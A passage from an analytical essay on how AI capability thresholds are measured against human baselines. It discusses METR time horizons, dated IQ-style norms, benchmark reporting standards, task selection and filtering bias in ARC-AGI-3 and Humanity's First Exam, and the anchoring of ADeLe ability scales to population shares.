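Correcting for these weaknesses can raise or lower the time horizons. Discarding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Random errors in the human times probably inflate the horizons of the most capable models. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for these errors might lower those horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

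ErnestScribbler also considers a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another. This would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of eight hours could really be three and a half or eighteen. The time it takes for horizons to double changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though it could change more if METR's stronger participants tended to get the harder tasks, which can't be checked from the public data. METR's results are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a system has reached a threshold set in human hours.

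The same proportional increase in human time also doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's task set to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that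 length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). In the January version, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. So "a week of human work" still refers mainly to work by people new to the project on well-defined tasks whose results a computer can check.

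### Why a threshold needs a date

Human performance also changes over the years. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans' average performance on IQ tests had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade. Researchers found similar gains in many other countries, and the rise became known as the Flynn effect. Publishers respond by renorming their tests, which means giving them to a new representative sample and setting that sample's average to 100. A person must then perform better than before to get the same score.

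Suppose a tester sets "human level" at the average score on 1980 norms, which have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If people gain three points a decade, the average person in 2010 scores 109 on those norms. A machine that scores 105 is at the 63rd percentile of the 1980 population but only the 39th percentile of the 2010 population. Whether it passes depends on which population it is compared with, so a threshold of "the average adult" is ambiguous unless it specifies a year.

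Scores can also fall. In Norway, the average score of military conscripts declined among men born after the mid-1970s. Heavy use of AI might weaken some skills too, though the evidence is thin. The best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, followed four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have caused the drop, and a result about one visual skill is weak evidence about others.

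The figures do show how a loss of skill would affect an undated threshold. A machine that found such growths in 25% of the same patients would have been worse than the doctors before the change and better than the doctors after it, without improving at all. Fixing the baseline at a date prevents this, and some companies' safety policies already use dated baselines. But a fixed baseline gradually stops describing the people the machine would work with or replace. For questions about jobs, an author could schedule a new baseline every few years and report results against both the old and the new one.

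### What testers report

Papers rarely report the conditions under which people were tested. Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers that introduced visual question-answering benchmarks, and 52 had no human baseline. Of the 49 that had one, 28 did not give the number of participants, only one stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the studies may still have been careful, but nobody can repeat them from the published descriptions.

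The benchmark V\* tests whether models can find small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but the participants in *HumanVQA* reached 60.6% on a sample of its questions under the most favourable conditions. The comparison is rough because the question formats differed. The participants also could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. A model that scored 80% would be above or below the human baseline depending on which of the two scores was used.

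An author could borrow the reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, because its three requirements for human baselines would suit almost any subject.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | number and qualifications | how the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | suitable summary statistics | uncertainty, reasons for choosing those statistics, and differences from the AI's test |
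| Conditions | time allowed and resources available | incentives, time actually spent, and any problems during testing |

Under the standard, testers without a human baseline have to explain why they have none and offer another way to interpret the scores. The standard covers only reporting, so a badly designed study could fully meet it.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the rest.

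Even that comparison had mismatched conditions. On a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, the experts had to pick out every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. The easier format can hide progress. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on it, but on the harder format o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

An author setting an AGI threshold should add the date, the number of attempts and the cost, which the standard's requirements for human baselines don't mention. A complete entry for the conditions might read: "Adults were tested at a test centre in March 2026, after 20 practice questions. They had one attempt per task and up to two hours. They could use a spreadsheet and web search, but AI tools were blocked. They were paid $40 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. The system has the same tools, time and number of attempts, and may cost no more than $80 per task."

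## Choosing the tasks

An author who has settled the people, the conditions and the date still has to choose the tasks. A task battery specifies what to test, which the phrase "cognitive tasks that humans can do" does not. With a list of 200 named tasks, from summarising a lease to finding the fault in a wiring diagram, the tester gives the people and the system the same work and compares their scores. Nobody has to define human ability, and two testers with opposite theories of intelligence should get the same result.

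The drawback is that the result covers only 200 tasks. How far it extends beyond them depends on how the author chose them. If someone draws 100 tasks at random from a larger collection and the system succeeds at all of them, it very probably succeeds on at least 97% of the collection. A system that failed on more than 3% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%). But this reasoning needs a collection to draw from, and there is no list of everything people can do comparable to a population register. Official databases of occupations come fairly close for jobs.

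A hand-picked list gives no such assurance. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", which means either green and first examined before some future date, or blue and first examined later. The evidence fits both descriptions, but an emerald first examined after that date would be green under one and blue under the other. Similarly, a model that answers every question on a legal test may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering legal questions when someone supplies the relevant text. These two descriptions imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current law. More questions of the same kind would not help to decide between them, but different kinds of question might.

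### Benchmarks that keep gaining tasks

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al.) proposes a living benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. If someone notices that the list omits an ordinary human ability, testers can add a task for it. It is also harder for developers to train a system for tasks that nobody has written yet.

The drawback is that a system can stop meeting the threshold as testers add tasks. Suppose a system must succeed on 90% of the tasks, and it succeeds on 92 of the first 100. If testers then find three more that it fails, its score drops to 92 out of 103, or 89%, and it no longer qualifies, even though the system hasn't changed. This could happen to any system with a few weaknesses, because the testers are looking for failures. A company that would owe money when AGI arrived could even pay for the search.

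In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation calls the gap between current AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the benchmark as systems improve. This is close to the tautological threshold "whatever machines haven't done yet", but a machine could still meet the standard if the designers looked for new tasks that people can do and it can't, and found none. Limiting the search can make this a usable test. Shane Legg, for example, gives teams some months to find a weakness.

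Changing the tasks also makes it hard to measure progress. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that the leading models all come to score near the top of AI benchmarks, and that developers replace these benchmarks within months. Human intelligence tests last for decades. A system that scores 75% on this year's tasks may therefore be very different from one that scored 75% on last year's.

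Numbered editions allow a benchmark to grow without moving the threshold. A contract can name the 2026 edition while new tasks go into the 2027 edition. Testers can run several systems on both to measure how much harder the new one is. The rule for adding tasks should not depend on how any particular system performs. Drawing new tasks at random from the work that people did during the year would meet this condition.

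### The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* fixes the kinds of task but leaves the individual questions open, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published it in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Under their definition, an AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them.

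To find out what such an adult can do, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory grew out of Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Later psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. For example, if people who quickly find the rule in a series of shapes are also quick with number series, regardless of their vocabulary, the method groups those two tests together. The theory arranges the results in three layers, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

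Hendrycks and colleagues call the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition. One of them, Kevin McGrew, has written much of the recent literature on the theory, so this is partly a self-assessment, but they do refer readers to the theory's critics. They adapt ten broad abilities from it and give each a tenth of the total score.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
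|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several bags | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a closed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
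| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after 48 hours of other activity | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil for one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 30 seconds with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

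A system needs 100% to count as AGI. The first version of the paper scored GPT-5 at 58%. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two models, although OpenAI has released several since. The 57% therefore describes AI in 2025 and is not an estimate for current systems.

Each ability consists of narrower ones worth a few points each, many with a stated pass mark. For example, a system earns both points for science if it gets the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for university credit. It earns four points for speech recognition if it makes fewer transcription errors than people do on both clear and noisy recordings. One working-memory task is to watch a film of up to three hours and answer questions about it, including some that the film doesn't answer.

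These pass marks are evidence of an ability and don't define it. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, because a developer may have trained the model on questions very similar to the test's. They ask graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. This partly addresses Goodman's problem, since a model that has only learned the published questions will do worse on rephrased or new ones.

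### Would a well-educated adult score 100%?

Hendrycks and colleagues don't report giving the whole battery to any group of people. For some parts, they use human scores from earlier benchmarks, such as 86% on a set of logic puzzles. For others, they set a round number, such as 80% on several visual reasoning tests, without saying how adults would do.

Most well-educated adults would probably fall short under the scoring rules. Ten points are for speed and six are for fluency, which means producing ideas, words or drawings quickly. A system earns each of these 16 points by at least matching the average or typical well-educated adult on one task. About half of well-educated adults are below that average on any given task. Well-educated adults would therefore lose about eight of the 16 points on average, and would score about 92% even if they answered everything else perfectly.

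Other parts are harder still. To get full marks for finding rules in patterns, a system must score at the 90th percentile of a human population, and it gets half marks for scoring between the 50th and 90th. The top Advanced Placement grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of those who sit the exam, who are not a random sample of teenagers. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus, which many graduates have never studied.

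Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a college degree. This changes the reference population. A reader of the one-sentence definition would expect an ordinary graduate to pass, but the battery describes a graduate who is at least average at everything and excellent at much of it. Such people must be very rare.

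The definition also comes close to being circular. The paper defines general knowledge as what most well-educated people are familiar with, or what is important enough that most of them have come across it. If "well-educated" means having a degree, a tester could survey graduates and keep the facts that most of them knew. But if it means having mastered the battery, the tester would need the battery to identify the people whose knowledge determines what goes into it.

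The circularity has little effect on most of the scoring. A grader can mark a physics exam without asking who is well-educated, so the definition passes the substitution test wherever it gives a task and a pass mark. The main exception is the 16 points for speed and fluency, which require a comparison with real adults. The grader has to decide which adults to recruit, and a schooling requirement like the one Burnell and colleagues use would settle that choice.

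Grading by hand is a bigger practical weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to issue their own scores and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. Most graders would probably agree about arithmetic, but they may not agree on whether a synthetic voice sounds "natural and not robotic", which is worth two points. Because AGI requires a score of 100%, one disputed point can change the verdict. If two graders judged 20 such points and had an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all 20 only about 36% of the time.

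The sample questions also favor people familiar with the United States. One asks who is president of the United States, and another plays the opening of "White Christmas" and stops before the last word of the title. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. A well-educated adult in Jakarta might fail several of them, so the reference population is in practice closer to well-educated Americans.

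### Disabled tools

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory depends on a rule that external tools, such as internet search, are switched off during the test. The grader gives the system some information, starts a new session and later asks for the information back. Many AI products compensate for weak memory by searching stored documents or by keeping a very long conversation in the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that search can hide a system's inability to learn from experience, and that long conversations become expensive and unreliable when a task takes weeks.

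Critics can reply that the rule has no clear principle behind it. The graders ran GPT-5 in a mode that lets it reason step by step before answering. Writing out the steps also uses a strength, producing text, to make up for a weakness in logic, and it takes more computing power. If inefficiency disqualifies searching through notes, it should disqualify step-by-step reasoning too.

Human testing offers a partial defence. An examiner who tests someone's memory takes away their notebook but lets them think before they answer. The boundary between the test-taker and their tools is easy to draw for people, because the body marks it, but much harder to draw for software, where the notes and the model may be on the same computers. The paper doesn't require the system to be a single component. It suggests that a separate module could provide long-term memory by continually adjusting the model, and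 it allows search for questions about current affairs.

An author can avoid most of this dispute by listing the system's parts before the test. If a company sells a model together with a store of notes, the tester can score the model with and without the notes and publish both results. The first score will matter to an employer who wants an assistant to remember a client's preferences, and the second to a researcher who wants to know whether models can learn continually.

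A related objection is that a generally intelligent system might fail the battery because it works differently from a person. Some people would fail for the same reason. Someone deaf from birth could lose most of the ten points for auditory processing and another two for auditory working memory, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. A score of 100% would be strong evidence that a system has the range of abilities the paper describes, but a score of 88% is much weaker evidence that it lacks that range, unless we know where it lost points. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total, partly because a system can have a good total despite one severe weakness.

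### Human tests for machines

A test made for people may measure something else in a machine. A battery copied from human tests could also omit the things machines do worst. Psychologists developed their tests to show how people differ, and factor analysis can find an ability only if people have it to different degrees. Something every adult does equally well, such as seeing how many fingers are on a hand, would never appear as a factor.

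Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this by going beyond the theory. They ask systems to count the fingers on a hand, and they give four points for not inventing facts and three for generating pictures and videos. They concede, though, that an AI makes a picture by direct computation, while a person usually needs tools.

Correlations between test scores raise another difficulty. A short battery works for people because someone who does well on a few varied tests will probably do well on others. Krakauer notes that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to these correlations, not to the number of things someone can do. Treating AI models as the people and benchmarks as the tests, he found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in typical human studies.

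A short battery may still be unreliable for machines. Developers improve models on many benchmarks at once, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations between benchmarks whatever the models have in common. In a similar analysis of models released in 2023 and early 2024, one factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. For the four models released from September 2024 onwards, it explained 64%, though Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm a change. Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately because, they say, reasoning tests predict people's other abilities well but may not do so for AI.

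### Choosing tasks by who can do them

Many benchmark designers try out candidate tasks on people or AI models and keep only some of the tasks. This filtering can create a gap between humans and AI where none existed. Suppose people solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, an AI system also solves 60, and success by one is unrelated to success by the other. Then both solve 36 tasks, only people solve 24, only the AI solves 24, and neither solves 16.

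| Tasks the designer keeps | Number of tasks | People's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Those that people solve | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| Those that the AI fails | 40 | 60% | 0% |
| Those that people solve and the AI fails | 24 | 100% | 0% |

The abilities are the same in every row. A designer could equally keep only the tasks that the AI solves, and the AI would then score 100% against people's 60%. Filtering has good uses, because a test that every model passes can't tell models apart, and a task that no person can do may be broken. But a score on filtered tasks can't show how a system compares with people on tasks in general.

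Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, used one of the strictest filters. The organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected it if any model answered correctly. As the University of Sydney (2026) explains, this is why the first results looked so much worse than those on other tests. The filter guaranteed low scores for the models used for filtering and made them likely for similar models, but not for later ones.

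### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 uses people to filter its tasks. Its environments are small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player must work out the rules and the goal. The designers avoid language, numbers and familiar symbols so that success depends as little as possible on prior knowledge. They also check that random moves almost never complete any level other than the introductory ones.

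An environment must then pass the "easy for humans" bar, which means that at least two of the ten people who try it complete every level. If fewer do, the designers watch recordings of the sessions, revise the environment and test it again. The preceding benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each task and at least two solved it.

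The bar is lower than its name suggests. If one person in ten can complete an environment, the chance that at least two of ten participants do so is:

> 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 26%

About a quarter of the environments that only 10% of people can complete would pass the filter at the first attempt. If 20% of people can complete an environment, its chance of passing rises to 62%. Many of the environments were easier than that, but passing the filter shows only that some people can solve them.

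The scoring adds a second human standard, the upper-median finisher on each level, and compares that player's number of actions with the system's:

> level score = (human baseline's actions ÷ system's actions)²

With a baseline of 10 actions, a system scores 25% if it takes 20 actions and 1% if it takes 100. A ratio above 1.15 counts as 1.15, so a lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels carry more weight, and the score for an environment can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that finishes four levels out of five can therefore score at most 10/15, or 67%.

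The designers set 100% as the mark to beat, but an average participant would score less. In an invented environment with one level, for example, six people finish in 20, 25, 32, 40, 50 and 80 actions, and four give up. The upper-median finisher took 40 actions. That person and the three faster finishers score 100%, the two slower ones score 64% and 25%, and the four who gave up score zero. The average for all ten is 49%. A system that scored 60% would look well short of human level on the leaderboard, even though it had beaten the average participant.

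When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model on the official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% with the official software, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI objected that this software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. With the adapter, the gap that the March scores seemed to show had closed within six months.

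The 62.7% is hard to interpret because different kinds of performance can produce it. A system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would get that score, because (1 ÷ 1.26)² is about 0.63. A system that matched the baseline in roughly 63% of the environments and scored zero in the rest would get it too. Someone choosing a system for unfamiliar work would probably prefer the first, so testers should publish the share of levels completed next to the score.

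### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined both kinds of filter. They wanted questions that people find easy and AI models sometimes get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They began with social media posts showing models making silly mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. A question qualified only if a model's failure would seem absurd.

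Their AI filter was fairly mild. Five models each tried every question four times, and a question stayed in if any of the 20 answers was wrong. If errors were independent, a question that every model answers correctly 95% of the time would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing. Many of the questions may therefore have been only slightly difficult, even for the models used as the filter. Kelly and colleagues then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one model also got wrong.

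For the human filter, four people answered each original question without calculators, web search or AI. Kelly and colleagues kept a question if at least three of the four got it right, then removed others that were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Human accuracy was 80.3% on the 315 candidates and 90.8% on the 136 that remained. The three-out-of-four rule guaranteed that the second figure would be at least 75%.

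Kelly and colleagues used the same four people's answers to choose the questions and to calculate the human score, which probably makes that score too high. If a new person has a 75% chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly, the recorded human score on the selected questions of that kind would average 86%, because the filter keeps those on which the four people happened to do well. Choosing the questions with one group of people and measuring the baseline with another would fix this.

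The final test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on all the questions in November 2026. The table gives results for six of them.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
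| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Both filters favoured people, yet 12 of the 18 models scored above 90.8% on a single try. The comparison isn't exact, because people answered only the original questions, but models did about equally well on originals and variants. Nearly all the models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished choosing questions, so the filter mostly picked out failures of an older generation of models.

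The last column measures reliability, since a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. Nobody gave people the same repeated test, so the lower scores there don't show that models are less reliable than people. If errors were independent, a person with a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four in a family right only 68% of the time on one try each. Most human errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter when copying the capitals from a sentence, and people presumably make slips on repeated tries too.

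People did best on picture questions and worst on arithmetic, symbol manipulation and logic, while models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A test's author could therefore favour either side by changing the proportion of picture questions. Filtering can also change that proportion unintentionally. Three of the original 23 categories, including calculations with dates, lost all their questions before the final version.

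Kelly and colleagues want designers to keep refreshing tests like this one as models improve. They expect people's idea of a basic skill to expand until it includes mathematics and programming that humans find difficult. A test refreshed in this way would help a company decide whether it can rely on a model, but passing it would no longer mean matching human ability. An author who needs a human comparison should keep using the edition from a particular date, with questions chosen before anyone knew how the system would score.

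## Building a rating scale with human anchors

Testers can compare a score on the 2026 edition of a test with other scores on that edition, but not with scores on a different test, because a raw score depends on how many hard questions the test contains. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, a language model that answered 62% of about 3,800 science questions correctly. If testers repeated each of the 699 most difficult questions 500 times in the test, the model would score below 40%.

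Percentiles depend on who took the test. A system at the 90th percentile of schoolchildren in algebra and the 60th percentile of law students in contract law is not necessarily better at algebra than at contract law. Percentiles also understate differences at the top, where moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th adds less than one point although the ability becomes ten times rarer. A system that outscores everyone gets the same percentile on an easy test as on a hard one, so the percentiles in *Levels of AGI* can't distinguish between such systems.

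An anchored scale is meant to solve both problems. Raters use its written descriptions to place questions from any test on the scale. Each level corresponds to a fixed share of people, so level 3 in reasoning is as rare as level 3 in chemistry. Romero and colleagues compare the scale to horsepower, a unit that applies to both mills and light bulbs.

### ADeLe's demand levels

The scales that Romero and colleagues try to anchor come from ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou and colleagues developed. Eleven of its 18 scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that a question has already appeared in books or online, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Volume keeps a task's length separate from the level of skill it requires. For example,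 ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they require no more skill at arithmetic.

A rubric for each scale describes the demands at every level from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high) and gives three examples per level. The same question can have very different levels on different scales. For example, in the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

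For most areas of knowledge, the levels follow the stages of education. Zhou and colleagues also assumed, as a rule of thumb, that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l.

| Level | Knowledge required | People who can answer, by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | elementary school | nearly everyone |
| 2 | middle school | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | high school | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
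| 5 | graduate or beyond | 1 in 10,000 |

The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each one. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86. However, people who worked on a project probably interpret its rubrics more alike than strangers would.

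To find a system's level on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that rate no higher on any other scale. They plot the system's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and read off the level at which the system succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B reaches 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hard questions doesn't change this figure, because the success rate at each level stays the same.

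These profiles help explain failures. If a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too weak. Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the demand levels whether a model would answer a question correctly, and on unfamiliar benchmarks it did better than the other methods they tried. The rubrics therefore seem to capture some of what makes questions hard for AI, but this doesn't show that the levels match the shares of people in the table.

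### From a success rate to a level

Romero and colleagues set out to replace the rule of thumb with estimates for the whole world population. They used questions from five sources with human results:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for younger pupils
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older Britons
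- ReliabilityBench, which 189 residents of the United States and Britain took

A language model first rates each question by ADeLe's rubrics. In a separate prompt, a model receives the question, the correct answer, a description of the people tested and their success rate, and estimates what share of people worldwide would succeed. It must allow for schooling, forgetting, age, health and language. In one PISA question, 19% of pupils correctly worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. Suppose the model lowers this to 3% for the world population.

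The next step turns this share, p, into a level. The method section gives two formulas, where B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level:

> L = −log_B(p)
>
> L = log_B(√B ÷ p) = ½ − log_B(p)

With a base of 10 and p = 3%, the first formula gives 1.5 and the second, which adds half a level, gives 2.0. Romero and colleagues present the second as ADeLe's rule of thumb and the first as their refinement of it. But their calibration equation includes the extra half level, while their explanation that levels 1 to 2 cover success rates of 1–10% fits only the first formula.

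The half level probably comes from the original ADeLe paper, which also defines the levels in two ways. One is the rule of thumb. In the other, Zhou and colleagues assign a question to the highest level l at which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who answers correctly. If 3% of people can answer a question, a group needs about 98 members for a 95% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 95%). Since 98 is close to 10², this definition puts the question at level 2.0, while the rule of thumb puts it at 2.5.

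| Share of people who succeed | −log₁₀(p) | ½ − log₁₀(p) | ADeLe's rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Each formula shifts every question by the same amount, so the discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between questions, but it does change what a threshold means. "Level 3" means one person in 1,000 by the first formula, about one in 320 by the second and one in 100 by the rule of thumb, so an author who uses such a level has to state the formula too.

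### A separate base for each ability

If the original scales were right, success would become ten times rarer with every level on every scale. To check this, Romero and colleagues took the questions that mainly demanded a given ability, averaged their estimated difficulty at each rubric level, and fitted a straight line through the averages. A slope of m gives a base of 10^m, meaning that each level makes success 10^m times rarer. The slope is 0.71 for knowledge and 1.50 for volume, which gives bases of about 5.1 and 32.

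With the simple formula, p = B^(−L), level 3 then means about one person in 33,000 for volume (32³) and one in 130 for knowledge (5.1³). But these figures leave out the height of the fitted line, which also affects the result. For volume, the line is:

> estimated level = 1.50 × rubric level − 0.55

At rubric level 3 this gives 3.95, which the calibration equation converts to about one person in 2,800. The table compares the two readings for five of the scales or groups of scales.

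| Ability | Base | Level 3 from the base alone | Level 3 from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 270 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 56 |

A base close to 1 means the levels hardly distinguish between people. On the fitted line for spatial reasoning, success is only 2.5 times rarer at level 5 than at level 1, whereas the original scale implied it would be 10,000 times rarer. Romero and colleagues conclude that the upper levels for comprehension and spatial reasoning are easier than intended, and suggest moving some questions to lower levels and writing harder ones.

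For understanding other minds, the slope was negative, which would mean that more people succeed as the questions become more demanding. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples at levels 3 and 4. A similar shortage could affect other scales, because most of the questions come from short school and reasoning tests. Level 5 for volume, for example, refers to tasks that take a competent person at least 16 hours, and a two-minute test provides little evidence about those.

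Even a well-calibrated level would not be a percentile. Suppose a machine answers half of 1,000 questions, each about a different village, and only one person in 1,000 can answer each question. If the same few people can answer them all, the machine is worse than those people. If each village is known only to its own residents, the machine knows far more about the villages than anybody alive. The success rate for each question is the same in both cases, so the claim "better than 99.9% of people" still requires complete score sheets from individuals.

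### How accurate the estimates were

Romero and colleagues had no test results from a sample of the whole world, so they could check their method only on a smaller problem. For many questions, they gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test.

| Test | Average error of the models | Average error of unadjusted subgroup scores | Correlation for the models | Correlation for unadjusted subgroup scores |
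|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03–0.04 | 0.07 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 0.12–0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 is three percentage points. On ICAR, the models' adjustments brought the subgroup scores closer to the truth. On TIMSS, the unadjusted subgroup scores ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately than the models' predictions did. Only two of the five models had a smaller average error than the unadjusted scores, and by less than one percentage point. The comparison of correlations is approximate, because the correlation for unadjusted scores is an average over countries, while those for the models seem to pool all their predictions.

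Romero and colleagues found two clusters of countries in the TIMSS result. One included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, and had a correlation of about 0.59. The other included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, and had a correlation of about 0.02, so the models' estimates there were almost unrelated to the true values. They see this difference as a useful measure of cultural distance and a reason to adapt the method to each context. It is a serious weakness for a world standard, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

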